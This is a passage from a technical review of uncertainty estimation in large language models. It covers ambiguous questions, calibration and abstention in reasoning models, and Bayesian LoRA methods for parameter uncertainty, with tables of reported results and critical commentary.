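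Clarification ensembling avoids this limit because it uses answers to altered questions as well as to the original. But it can't help when the wording is already clear enough and more than one answer is valid. For example, several drugs are reasonable answers to "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" Tomov and colleagues study questions of this kind.

To test the theory, the researchers estimated the true probability of each answer by counting how often Wikipedia supports it. For "What is the name of one princess in *Frozen*?", they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. They did this for 468 questions from MAQA, a dataset of questions with several answers, and 2,553 from AmbigQA, and compared the results with TriviaQA, where they assumed that each question has one answer. The scores below show how often an estimator gave the higher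 uncertainty to whichever of two questions had the larger error, so 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover six versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, except for disagreement among models, where they cover two groups of three.

| Estimator | TriviaQA | MAQA questions | AmbigQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy over answers with different meanings | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
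| Small neural network reading internal activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The drop is large, and on the most ambiguous questions many estimators ranked the errors backwards. But "error" here means how far the model's answer proportions are from Wikipedia's. A model that names Elsa 95% of the time and Anna 5% has an error of nearly 0.4, even though it never gives a wrong answer. The experiment shows that the estimators can't detect this kind of mismatch, but it is weaker evidence that they can't detect false answers.

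Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) did look at false answers when they introduced the *MAQA* dataset, and their results were milder. The dataset has 2,042 questions with several right answers, and they asked the models to list all of them. On factual questions, the average AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.749 with one right answer to 0.682 with several, while that of agreement between repeated responses fell only from 0.810 to 0.788. The format explains much of the difference from Tomov and colleagues, because asking for every valid answer avoids some of the confusion. A model that knows both princesses can list both every time, so its lists will agree, but if it may name only one, its answers will vary.

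On AmbigQA itself, Yang and colleagues found almost no difference for Llama 3 8B between questions with one answer, where agreement scored 0.823, and questions with several, where it scored 0.825. They attribute this to the model choosing one reading and answering that, which leaves little variation in its answers for an estimator to misinterpret. Agreement can then help indicate whether the answer fits the chosen reading, but not whether the user meant that reading.

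A newer experiment with more uncertainty measures did find that ambiguity makes uncertainty a worse predictor of errors. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, applied six measures to five models. One ambiguous question was what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word, for which both "anagram" and "dyslexia" are acceptable answers. Errors became much more common as uncertainty rose on clear questions, but the error rate on ambiguous ones was similar at low and high uncertainty.

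They then gave an error predictor information about whether each question was ambiguous. On standard datasets, this improved individual measures by more than 10 points on the prediction–rejection ratio. The ratio scores how much accuracy rises when a system withholds its most uncertain answers, with 100 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. The ambiguity information even helped on TriviaQA, where about 16% of the questions are ambiguous. Tomov and colleagues' clear-question baseline therefore included some ambiguous questions, so the drop they measured is more likely to be too small than too large.

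That information is hard to get for a new question. For Llama 3.1 8B, answer entropy identified the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA with an AUROC of only 0.54, close to Hou and colleagues' figure for GPT-3.5. A probe of the model's internal activations reached 0.73, so the activations apparently contain some information about ambiguity that is missing from the model's sampled answers.

### Do models ask what the user meant?

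Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognized 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. That range overstates how well they could tell ambiguous questions from clear ones, because most were noticeably worse at recognizing clear questions and tended to call too many questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, recognizing about 90% of the clear questions but no more than 27% of the ambiguous ones.

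When told to answer the questions, the models did so more than 95% of the time. The Claude models responded with clarifying questions most often, but to only about 5% of ambiguous questions. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions rarer, although the passages could have shown the models that there were several readings. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers, but they didn't test that explanation. The models they tested, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, are now fairly old, and a prompt that asks for an answer doesn't encourage clarifying questions.

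A model's stated confidence may be more useful here than its behaviour. *Why Don't You Know?* tested models on deliberately incomplete questions and rewarded low confidence when a model answered a question it should have queried. Asking the model to state its confidence was the best method for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the second best for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. Software could therefore ask the user for details when the stated confidence is low, even if the model wouldn't ask by itself.

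Tang and colleagues tested newer models, up to GPT-5.5, and argue that the right response depends on what a model knows. Their method, CircleClar, has the model list every plausible answer, write a clarified question for each, and answer each clarified question several times. It keeps only the answers that the model gives reliably. The model should abstain if no answers remain, give the answer if one remains, and ask the user to clarify if two or more remain. In most settings, this produced better decisions than asking the model to choose directly between the three responses. Explaining the rule to the model brought little consistent improvement. So even newer models don't reliably ask for clarification when they can find several answers.

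In the same experiments, most existing ambiguity measures performed close to chance. This doesn't overturn Hou and colleagues' result, because the task was different. Tang and colleagues counted a question as ambiguous for a model only if the model could answer at least two of its readings, and their main test set contained only questions that AmbigQA already marks as ambiguous. A measure therefore had to detect what the model knew, not just that the question was missing a detail.

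The rule has two weaknesses. A model that consistently repeats a false answer will pass the check. A model that knows only the 2016 film will name Johansson without asking, which is wrong for a user who meant the cartoon. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out readings a model can recognize but can't answer.

Asking for clarification every time would be a poor remedy, since more than half of the search questions behind AmbigQA have several plausible answers. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people and language models in task dialogues and found that people rarely asked about ambiguous wording, while the models sometimes did. People usually made an assumption and carried on, even though the confusion sometimes resurfaced later. For a low-stakes question, stating the assumption is often enough, as in "In the 2016 film, it was Scarlett Johansson."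 A user who meant the cartoon can then say so.

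## Reasoning uncertainty: doubt that builds up over many steps

A question can be perfectly clear and still take many steps to answer, and a model can go wrong at any of them. Many models now write out their steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If each of n steps is right with probability p, and the steps are independent, then

P(all n steps right) = pⁿ.

If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a chain of 20 steps succeeds about 67% of the time, and a chain of 50 steps about 36% of the time.

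### Why step errors don't simply multiply

The formula assumes that every mistake stays in the chain. But reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains before answering, often go back over their work. If later steps repair three-quarters of the mistakes, the rate of uncorrected mistakes falls from 2% to 0.5% per step, and a 50-step chain succeeds 78% of the time.

The assumption that steps fail independently is also doubtful. A model might get every step right on 98% of problems and every step wrong on the rest. Its steps would still be 98% accurate, but a chain of any length would succeed 98% of the time. Or it might make exactly one mistake in every 50-step chain, in which case its steps would again be 98% accurate but every chain would contain an error.

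A chain of reasoning that contains a mistake can still end in the right answer, because some steps don't affect the answer. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (Da, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking what season it is in Canada when it is summer in Australia. Some models digress into what causes the seasons, and they can get that wrong and still name the right season. Different lines of reasoning can also reach the same answer, even if some contain leaps in logic.

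This matters for confidence scores, because the probability of an answer is an average over all the chains the model might have written:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(chain | question) × p(answer | question, chain), summed over the possible chains.

The probability of the answer token after a single chain of reasoning leaves out any doubt about the earlier steps. Suppose 11 out of 20 chains conclude that Walter Matthau was 34 when his first film came out. In each of those 11 chains, the token "34" might get a probability of 99%, although its average over all 20 chains is about 55%.

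*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that read images and found that reasoning made token probabilities worse calibrated in most settings. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the expected calibration error (ECE) of one InternVL3 model rose from 0.047 to 0.200. But agreement among sampled answers became better calibrated in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a comparison. Ou and colleagues tested 21 uncertainty measures with and without written reasoning. They found that the best measure depended on the task and on whether the model wrote out its reasoning, though two measures of agreement did best overall.

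### CoT-UQ: scoring the steps of one chain

Sampling many chains is expensive. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, instead try to get a better confidence score from a single chain by using its steps as well as its answer. First, a prompt makes the model number its steps. The model then picks out keywords from each step, such as names and figures, and rates how important each one is to the final answer, from 1 to 10. Finally, software looks up the probability p(w) that the model gave each keyword w while writing it, and averages these with the importance ratings t as weights:

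confidence = Σ t × p(w) / Σ t, summed over the keywords.

Suppose a model works out Matthau's age in his first film in three steps. It takes 1955 as the year of the film (probability 50%, importance 10) and 1920 as his birth year (95%, importance 8), and subtracts to get 35 (99%, importance 6). The confidence is the average probability, weighted by importance, which is (10 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.99) / 24, or 0.77. Using only the final step would have given 0.99, so the weighted average reflects some of the doubt about the film's year.

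But 0.77 still looks too high, because the calculation needs all three keywords to be right and the product of their probabilities is only 0.47. An average lets strong steps make up for a weak one, which is a bigger problem when people read the score as a probability than when they only use it to rank answers. The method also can't detect that 35 is a year too high, because the model skipped the step of checking Matthau's birthday, and a skipped step has no keywords to score.

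Zhang and Zhang also adapt P(True), the procedure that asks a model whether its own answer is true, by adding the steps or keywords to that second prompt. They tested both versions on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 2 13B with 14,563 questions from five datasets. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining several facts, while GSM8K, SVAMP and ASDiv contain school mathematics. AUROC rose for every score they tried, by 5.9 points on average. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

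| Score and dataset | AUROC without CoT-UQ | AUROC with CoT-UQ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.568 | 0.700 |
| Lowest token probability, GSM8K | 0.550 | 0.631 |
| P(True), 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.536 | 0.578 |
| P(True), GSM8K | 0.482 | 0.526 |

The largest gain was 16.8 points, for Llama 2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Still, the best result in any setting was the 0.700 in the table, so the method raises scores from close to chance to mediocre. The P(True) gains may also be slightly overstated, because Zhang and Zhang based their advice to use keywords for factual questions and whole steps for mathematics on comparisons that used some of the same datasets. They describe the scores as better calibrated, but their main results are all AUROC, which doesn't measure calibration.

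### Comparing explanations, and backing up

Da and colleagues' method, TopologyUQ, compares several explanations of the same answer. The model lists the sub-questions it needs to settle, answers each one, and links them into a graph that runs from the original question to the conclusion. The model repeats this, say, ten times, and software then computes how much editing it would take to turn each graph into each of the others. Changing a step counts as a larger edit if the new step has a very different meaning. The uncertainty score is the variance of these distances.

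The variance of the distances between explanations is an odd measure of uncertainty, because it can be low even when the model reasons differently each time. This would happen if every explanation differed from every other by about the same large amount. The average distance would avoid this problem.

The experiments also don't show whether the score predicts wrong answers. Da and colleagues compared it with faithfulness, which is how much the model's answer depends on its complete explanation. They measured faithfulness by making the model answer early. A good score should correlate negatively with faithfulness. On GSM8K the correlation was −0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B and −0.35 for GPT-4o mini, better than the four alternatives. But it was +0.12 for Phi-4, which was poor at producing the graphs, and close to zero for GPT-4o mini on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. TopologyUQ seems more useful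 for checking a line of argument, for example in teaching, than for deciding whether to trust the answer.

In 2024, Yin and colleagues proposed a more active approach called uncertainty-aware adaptive guidance (UAG). Software monitors the next-token probabilities while the model writes. When the probabilities drop, the software goes back to an earlier, more certain point and has the model continue from there. Liu and colleagues class both UAG and CoT-UQ as methods that need only one round of generation but require access to the model's internals. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider shift towards systems that use uncertainty to trigger self-correction instead of only reporting it afterwards.

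This approach can misfire because a low token probability doesn't always mean a mistake. The model may be choosing between two good ways to word the same step. The approach also misses confident mistakes, because the probability never drops and nothing triggers a return.

### Do reasoning models state better confidence?

All these methods add machinery around the model. A simpler approach is to let the model think for longer and hope that it also judges its own answer better.

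*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models are usually better calibrated than ordinary ones. The study compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary versions built on the same base, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Each model chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The published results for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error. With both left out, the reasoning model still did better on every measure in 21 of 24 comparisons.

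Higher accuracy doesn't explain the whole improvement. On NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was right 57% of the time, compared with 64% for its non-reasoning counterpart. But GLM-Z1 still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

To find out which part of the reasoning helps, Yoon and colleagues took chains that one model, R1-Distill-Qwen, had written for TriviaQA questions. They removed one ingredient at a time and asked the model for its answer and confidence again:

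| Chain shown to the model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part that assesses its confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedges such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without detours and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No chain | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Detours and backtracking matter most for calibration. Without them, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning chain, even though its accuracy hardly changed. Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because it mostly gave 95% confidence to right answers and 65% to wrong ones.

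GPT-4.1 removed the detours by keeping only the parts that supported the final answer. The edited chain was therefore one-sided, which may inflate the model's confidence more than a chain that was simple from the start. But in a separate test, ordinary models also became better calibrated when their prompt included three examples of this exploratory style. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

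More reasoning isn't always better. Adding "Wait" to the end of reasoning models' chains to make them continue brought no reliable improvement. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) hypothesizes that extra reasoning could do harm by making a chain more consistent with itself, which leads the model to report more confidence whether or not the conclusion is true.

Results for newer models are mixed. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) again found that stated confidence tracks accuracy more closely in reasoning models. They also use round numbers less often, with 61% of their confidence figures being multiples of five, compared with 91% for ordinary chat models. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after solving each problem. The later figure was often better, but on logic problems Claude became worse at judging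 whether it had succeeded, as its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

Reasoning models' internal activations may also be a better guide to whether their answers are correct than the confidence they state. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), the models' stated confidence on factual questions was too high, while a simple probe of their internal activations was well calibrated. Training Qwen3-14B to state the probe's estimate cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.178 to 0.024, and from 0.542 to 0.113 on types of questions outside the training data.

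### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

The questions in Yoon and colleagues' experiments all have answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram. The right response is to abstain, which here includes asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem.

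Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had made s1.1 more accurate. Raising s1.1's thinking budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens further improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat on one set of incomplete mathematics problems and got worse on another. The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

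*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the widely quoted 24% is an average over only two pairs of models. The software also cut off the models' thinking after about 4,000 tokens and forced a final answer, which may have contributed to the figure.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) support this finding with a broader comparison in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They tested reasoning and ordinary versions from six model families, allowing up to 10,000 tokens per response and warning in the prompt that information might be missing. The reasoning versions were still worse at abstaining than the ordinary ones, and had a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. Their reasoning chains were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, although the first quarter or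 so was enough to identify what was missing.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested people. The 83 participants whose results they kept abstained more reliably than any of the reasoning models, and spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The comparison probably favours the participants, because they saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between two labels, while the models had to decline in their own words.

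The effect of thinking time is less consistent. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which uses instructions for robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to abstain in 24.2% of the cases with too little information without thinking, 18.9% with a thinking budget of 128 tokens, and 23.2% with 2,048. It also abstained in about 71% of the cases that did contain enough information, so abstaining more often would not by itself be an improvement.

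These results are compatible with Yoon and colleagues' findings because stating a confidence and declining to answer are different tasks. On a trivia question, considering alternatives can expose a weak answer and lower the model's confidence. When a premise is missing, considering alternatives can lead the model to try assumptions until one produces an answer. Yoon and colleagues also asked for a confidence every time, whereas a model has to abstain without being asked.

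Software that asks a model for its confidence and abstains when it is low may not catch reasoning errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence is a better predictor of whether a model will answer than of whether the answer is right, in both reasoning and ordinary models. A model that has come to treat an assumption as fact during its reasoning may therefore also report high confidence.

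The models often notice the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues found doubts in the reasoning chains that were missing from the final answers. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, with no rate given for the first 16. Qwen3-4B typically points out the missing rate, assumes one anyway, and gives an exact price. When it identified a missing premise in its chain, it still invented an answer more than 40% of the time.

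On 744 test questions, Qwen3-4B handled 91% of the answerable ones correctly but only 47% of the unanswerable ones. Adding two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to answer if the information was sufficient and abstain if not, raised its score on unanswerable questions to 75% and barely changed its performance on answerable ones. Li and Gu then used only the payphone problem to train the model to behave without that prompt as it did with it, which raised the score on unanswerable questions to 86%. Although the training problem was arithmetic, abstention also rose substantially on history questions and nearly tripled on graduate-level science, to 72.5%. The gain disappeared when they put the missing rate back into the problem and repeated the training, so it depended on the missing information.

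The trained model also got fewer of the answerable questions right, 87% instead of 91%, and wrongly abstained on 3% of them. But if one arithmetic problem can change the model's behavior so much, the original failure probably came more from a habit of answering anyway than from an inability to spot missing information. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* attributes that habit to training that rewards correct answers and never rewards declining to answer.

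## Parameter uncertainty: what the model never learned

A model can get a clear, one-step question wrong because training never taught it the fact. Gemma probably made this kind of mistake when it named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger gap, in which a model trained mainly on English may be very uncertain in a language with little written material. Training on more text in that language would reduce the uncertainty.

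Parameter uncertainty is doubt about which weights the training data support. Training ends with one setting of the weights, but many other settings would fit the data about as well. If nearly all of them give the same answer to a question, the data determine the answer. If their answers differ, the model's answer depends partly on which setting training happened to reach.

### Averaging over many models

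The Bayesian ideal is to use every plausible setting instead of one. Each setting w counts according to how plausible it was beforehand and how well it explains the training data:

p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) × p(w).

The prediction is then a weighted average (strictly an integral, because weights vary continuously):

p(answer | question, data) = Σ p(answer | question, w) × p(w | data), summed over the possible settings.

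Suppose a question has two possible answers and only two parameter settings are plausible, both equally. One setting gives the answers 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. The average is 50/50, which has an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693. Each setting on its own has an entropy of −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.325. By the entropy formula given earlier, the difference of 0.368 is the parameter part of the uncertainty, which comes from disagreement between the settings. If both settings had given 50/50, the total would still be 0.693, but the parameter part would be zero.

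*Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander, 2024) illustrates the difference with unfinished sentences. "The color of the sky is" has several good endings, and no amount of training would reduce them to one. "Large language models are" is simple to complete for a model that has learned the term, but a model trained on text from before the term existed has no basis for an answer. Its token probabilities might not show this lack of knowledge, but uncertainty about its weights should.

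Their third example is "The square root of 123456789 equals". It has one right answer, but they classify the uncertainty as aleatoric because the model's architecture may be unable to compute the answer however much training it gets. Hou and colleagues treated doubt about 2+3 as missing knowledge, so the two papers would probably disagree about this case. Balabanov and Linander's definition of parameter uncertainty covers only what more data could settle, so it excludes some of what a model gets wrong.

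Nobody can carry out the full average for a large model. Describing how the plausible values of 7 billion weights vary together would take a table with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. The usual substitute is a deep ensemble, in which developers train the same network several times from different random starting points and average the predictions. *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) reports that one copy of LLaMA 13B, an open model from Meta, takes up 25 GB, so five would need 125 GB. Earlier researchers who built ensembles by retraining all the weights had to use GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.

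Monte Carlo dropout needs only one copy of the model. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step so the network can't rely too heavily on any one part. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on when the model answers and treats the output of each pass as the prediction of a slightly different model. Because both methods need repeated passes or several copies, Liu and colleagues consider them infeasible for large language models.

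### Small adapters instead of whole models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes ensembles much smaller. Instead of changing a large weight matrix W, it leaves W alone and trains a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

new weights = W + αBA,

where α is a fixed scaling factor. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, the two together have only 65,536. The pair is an adapter, and an adapter for LLaMA 13B takes up about 30 MB.

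Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph trained five adapters for the same base model on the same multiple-choice questions. B starts at zero, so every member begins as an exact copy of the base model. The members then drift apart because A starts with different random values and because each member sees the questions in a different order. To answer a question, the software runs each member in turn and averages their probabilities:

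p(answer) = (1/M) × Σ pₘ(answer), summed over the M members.

For most settings, the ensemble was both more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter. Monte Carlo dropout with the same number of passes brought only a marginal improvement. Trying up to 20 adapters showed that each extra member helped less than the one before. These are the results for the ensembles of five:

| Question set | Training questions | Accuracy | ECE |
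|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 83% | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 85% | 0.07 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,249 | 86% | 0.09 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 69% | 0.19 |
| MMLU social sciences | 397 | 60% | 0.28 |
| MMLU science and mathematics | 411 | 41% | 0.40 |

If the calibration error in the last row is all overconfidence, the ensemble's average confidence was about 81%, while its accuracy was 41%. Calibration was worst on the questions with the least training data, but those questions were also harder.

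Much of this overconfidence seems to come from the additional training. On CommonsenseQA, the original LLaMA 13B with three worked examples in its prompt was well calibrated but often wrong, while a single adapter was more accurate but overconfident when wrong. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph also tried very strong weight decay, which pulls B towards zero, keeping each member close to the base model. This usually improved calibration but often reduced accuracy somewhat.

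Adapters save more memory than time. Every ensemble member must still process the question, so five members need about five passes. Liu and colleagues raise the same objection to the older methods. Ou and colleagues rate the amount of computation LoRA ensembles need as high.

### BLoRA and BLoB

An ensemble of five models represents the plausible weights as five points. Two related methods represent those weights with a bell curve around a single trained adapter.

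The first is the method that Liu and colleagues call BLoRA and its developers call Laplace-LoRA. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, train one adapter in the ordinary way and then measure how quickly its fit to the training data gets worse as its weights move. For a single weight, the rule is

variance = 1 / (curvature + λ),

where λ sets how far the weight could plausibly lie from zero before training. If the fit gets worse sharply, the curvature is high and the data pin the weight down. With λ = 1, a curvature of 99 gives a variance of 0.01. A curvature of zero gives a variance of 1, the same as before training, because the data contained no information about that weight. The method turns this spread in the weights into a spread in the model's scores for each answer, draws samples from it, and averages the resulting probabilities.

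The second is Bayesian low-rank adaptation by backpropagation, or BLoB. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, learn a mean and a variance for every entry of A during training, and keep B as an ordinary matrix. Training minimizes

−(average log-probability of the training answers) + (distance of the learned bell curve from the starting one).

The first term alone would shrink the variances, because random noise usually makes the fit worse. The second term keeps them from shrinking to zero unless the data justify it. At test time, the software draws ten versions of A and averages their predictions.

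Wang, Shi and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 2 7B. Their ensemble had three members, and the figures are expected calibration errors:

| Question set | One adapter | Ensemble | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 0.298 | 0.285 | 0.042 | 0.094 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.206 | 0.209 | 0.074 | 0.030 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.290 | 0.292 | 0.163 | 0.096 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.333 | 0.036 |

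BLoB's accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the single adapter's on all four sets. The ensemble hardly helped, a much worse result than Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph's. This may be because it had only three members or because the base model was different. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues also ran ensembles of three on Llama 2 7B and found a moderate gain. On the small WinoGrande set, the ensemble reduced the error from 0.312 to 0.247, while their own method reduced it to 0.021.

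The calibration error of 0.333 for Laplace-LoRA on ARC-Easy looks like the result of a failed run rather than a property of the method. Accuracy was 80%, and a model that is right 80% of the time can be overconfident by at most 20 points on average, so much of the error must be underconfidence. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues reported 0.054 on the same questions. Comparisons like this depend heavily on how well a research team tunes the competing methods.

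Averaging accounts for only part of BLoB's gain. When Wang, Shi and colleagues used the mean weights without sampling, the error on the small WinoGrande set was 0.206. Training with noise therefore removed about 9 of the 20 points, and averaging ten samples removed the other 11. They note that BLoB applies only during fine-tuning, and that they tested it on choosing between fixed answers, not on writing text.

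A newer variant, *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026), reports similar gains on larger models. It cut calibration error by up to 84% on models of 7 to 30 billion parameters, at about 1.2 times the training cost of ordinary LoRA.

### Better calibration with a single number

A lower calibration error doesn't prove that a method has measured parameter uncertainty, because almost anything that makes an overconfident model less confident improves its calibration. An ensemble averages its members' probabilities, so its highest probability can't exceed the average of their highest probabilities. It is therefore never more confident than its members are on average, and it is less confident whenever they favor different answers.

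Temperature scaling is the simplest way to lower calibration error. It divides the scores behind the probabilities by one number, fitted on held-out questions. A value of 2, for example, turns 90/10 into 75/25. The number is the same for every question and contains no information about which facts the model lacks. Yet Yang, Robeyns and colleagues found the method very competitive. On ARC-Challenge, it cut the error from 0.261 to 0.046, compared with 0.075 for Laplace-LoRA. Laplace-LoRA did better on the other five question sets and can also work without held-out questions, which helps when labeled data are scarce.

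Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, repeated the comparison on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling again performed about as well as BLoB and training-free Bayesianization, which adds as much noise to a finished adapter as it can without losing much accuracy. All the methods had nearly the same accuracy, which Samplawski and colleagues attribute to the base model's existing knowledge. Many standard question sets also leave little to learn. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so the experiment mostly used a lot of compute to recalibrate a model that already knew the material.

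With Qwen3 8B on WinoGrande, the Bayesian methods were better calibrated than a single adapter after training on the small sets, but the gap closed as the training set grew. Parameter uncertainty should shrink in this way, since more data leave fewer plausible settings of the weights.

A test with medical images gave a less clear result. Samplawski and colleagues added visual noise to radiology scans until accuracy dropped sharply. The entropy of ordinary adapters stayed low even on the scans they misread. BLoB, Laplace-LoRA and some of the other Bayesian methods became more uncertain, but so did the adapter with temperature scaling.

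The best evidence that measuring disagreement is useful comes from active learning, in which a model helps choose its own training data. Samplawski and colleagues began with ten labeled examples of a task that matches graphs to equations. After each round of training, they added labels for the ten examples on which the Bayesian samples disagreed most. For the non-Bayesian methods, they chose the examples with the highest entropy. Apart from Laplace-LoRA, the Bayesian methods ended up giving higher probabilities to the right answers than the non-Bayesian methods did. Parameter uncertainty suits this task because the samples disagree where more data would change the model. But the experiment varied the training method along with the selection rule, so better-chosen examples may not explain the whole gain.

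The computation and memory these methods need also limit how widely they can be used. Ten samples require ten full passes through the model, and Laplace-LoRA needed far more memory than the others when answering questions with large models. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier should probably collect some held-out questions and use temperature scaling.

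### Why agreement between adapters doesn't prove knowledge

Adapters trained from one base model inherit the same gaps. If the original training data never mentioned *The Kentuckian*, five adapters trained on a few thousand science questions won't have learned about it either. They may all answer *The Gangster* with 90% confidence. The entropy of their averaged prediction would then equal the average of their individual entropies, so the parameter part would be zero, even though none of them learned the fact needed to answer.

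The Bayesian version of the argument makes the same assumption. Balabanov and Linander start from a normal distribution centered on the pretrained weights and update it with the fine-tuning data. They treat the pretrained weights as prior knowledge and deliberately don't ask where it came from. The result measures uncertainty about how a small dataset should change the model, but not about what the model learned from the much larger pretraining text.

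Results on unfamiliar subjects are consistent with this limitation. Wang, Shi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on elementary science questions and tested it on college physics, where every method scored around 30% on questions with four options. The calibration error was 0.296 for a single adapter, 0.175 for the ensemble and 0.183 for BLoB. Averaging reduced the error, but the models were still far too confident in answers that were mostly guesses. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph tested whether low confidence could identify questions from subjects outside the fine-tuning data. In some of their tests, the AUROC was around 0.5 or lower for every method, including the ensembles. They suspect that the models had partly learned to handle the new subjects, in which case high confidence would not always be a mistake.

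Shared gaps would also explain why, in Taparia and colleagues' study, disagreement among lightly retrained copies of one model didn't predict errors on trivia. When Tomov and colleagues compared different models, disagreement predicted trivia errors much better, although the two studies define error differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. Models with different training histories probably have fewer gaps in common, but they can still share some, since a fact that is rare in one large collection of text is likely to be rare in another.

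### Reading the model's activations

Training a probe on the model's internal activations takes less compute. Liu and colleagues describe one version, supervised uncertainty estimation, in which a separate small model learns to predict confidence from the language model's activations and token probabilities. Their survey lists this method and a similar one, SAPLMA, under both parameter and prediction uncertainty. Once trained, the probe can score an answer without running several copies of the model.

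A probe could also catch an error that every adapter shares, because it learns which internal patterns tend to accompany wrong answers instead of relying on disagreement between adapters. Those patterns may be present even when the model would give the same wrong answer every time. As noted earlier, simple probes can separate right answers from wrong ones even when stated confidence barely does.

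A probe is trained on labeled answers, so it may not work well on kinds of questions those answers don't cover, as Kadavath and colleagues found with P(IK). This makes probes less useful for finding gaps in knowledge, because the topics a model has learned least about are often ones for which nobody has collected labeled answers.

A low probe score also doesn't show why the answer is likely to be wrong. Staliūnaitė and colleagues detected ambiguous questions from a model's activations, so a probe trained to predict errors may be detecting ambiguity as well as missing knowledge.

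## Prediction uncertainty: answers that change between samples

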